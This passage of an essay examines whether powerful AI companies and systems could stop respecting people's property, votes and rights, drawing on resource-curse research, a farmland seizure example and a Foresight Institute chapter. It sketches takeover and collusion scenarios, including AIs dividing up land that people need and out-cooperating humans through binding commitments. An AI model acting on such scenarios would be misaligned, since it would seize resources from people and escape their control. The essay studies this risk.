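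The political scientist Michael Ross found support for this idea in 2001. Among 113 countries studied from 1971 to 1997, those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences. Oil money let governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for security forces.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding in 2011. Oil-rich countries may have been autocratic for other reasons, so Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800. They found that growing resource income did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept much of the money for most of that period. Oil income did seem to help autocracies survive after governments took control of their oil in the 1970s.

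Both sides can explain Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and now has a huge public investment fund. Many leading AI companies are also in an established democracy, so Norway is a relevant precedent. But even an oil-rich ruler needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could remove that need too, a situation no oil state has faced.

### When taking becomes cheaper than trading

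Shares, pensions, votes and the right to refuse protect people only while someone enforces them. Andreessen borrows the economist David Friedman's observation that people do things for one another out of love, for money or because of force. He argues that love does not scale and force has failed, so the economy should run on money. But a powerful participant has a selfish reason to pay people only while paying them costs less than forcing them.

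Suppose an AI company wants farmland that would be worth $100 billion to it, and the owners will sell for $60 billion. If it seized the land, everyone else would cut off its trade and fight back, which would cost it $200 billion. So the company buys the land and gains $40 billion. Now suppose it has grown so large that everyone else together could do only $10 billion of damage to it. It would then gain $90 billion by seizing the land. The owners would still have a legal right to refuse to sell, but they could no longer enforce it.

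The Foresight Institute chapter acknowledges this condition. While every participant is small compared with the rest, each has an interest in upholding rules that let it benefit from the others' work. If one becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world combined, the shared expectation that dealings will be voluntary can collapse. The chapter attributes humanity's treatment of animals to the absence of any voluntary framework between species, and it expresses hope that people can set boundaries with AIs in advance. But animals were also too weak to enforce a boundary, and people would be too if the condition failed.

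The chapter proposes that AI systems and institutions watch one another. Any that controlled physical equipment could stop the others from misusing theirs. Computer security would have to hold however intelligent the attacker was. The chapter quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expected that "many, many AIs" would work to stop the occasional bad actor. It also recommends using new technology to strengthen people rather than weakening AI.

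Strong powers that check one another can protect the weak. Luxembourg is one of the richest countries in the world, though it has only about a thousand soldiers. Any of its neighbors could overrun it, but each gains more from a Europe where nobody does. Germany occupied it in both world wars, when German leaders thought they could defeat the powers that might have objected.

But when powerful parties keep one another in check, they do not always protect everyone else. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that were wary of one another agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part. AI systems could likewise prevent any one of them from dominating while dividing up land that people needed. The chapter itself warns that AIs able to inspect each other's code could "out-cooperate" people by making binding commitments that people cannot match.

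The market also doesn't keep participants small. The investors in the pension example took over most of the world's wealth without breaking any rule, and AI companies are racing to get ahead of one another. The chapter expresses hope that many specialized AIs will do better than one general system, which would leave little reason to build a dominant one. If they don't, some government would have to limit the largest participants. Kulveit and colleagues think such outside checks could fail together. A government that depended on AI companies for its revenue, advice and defense would find it hard to restrain them, and voters who got their news from AI might not press it to. People have more power to demand shares, votes and legal limits while employers and governments still need their work.
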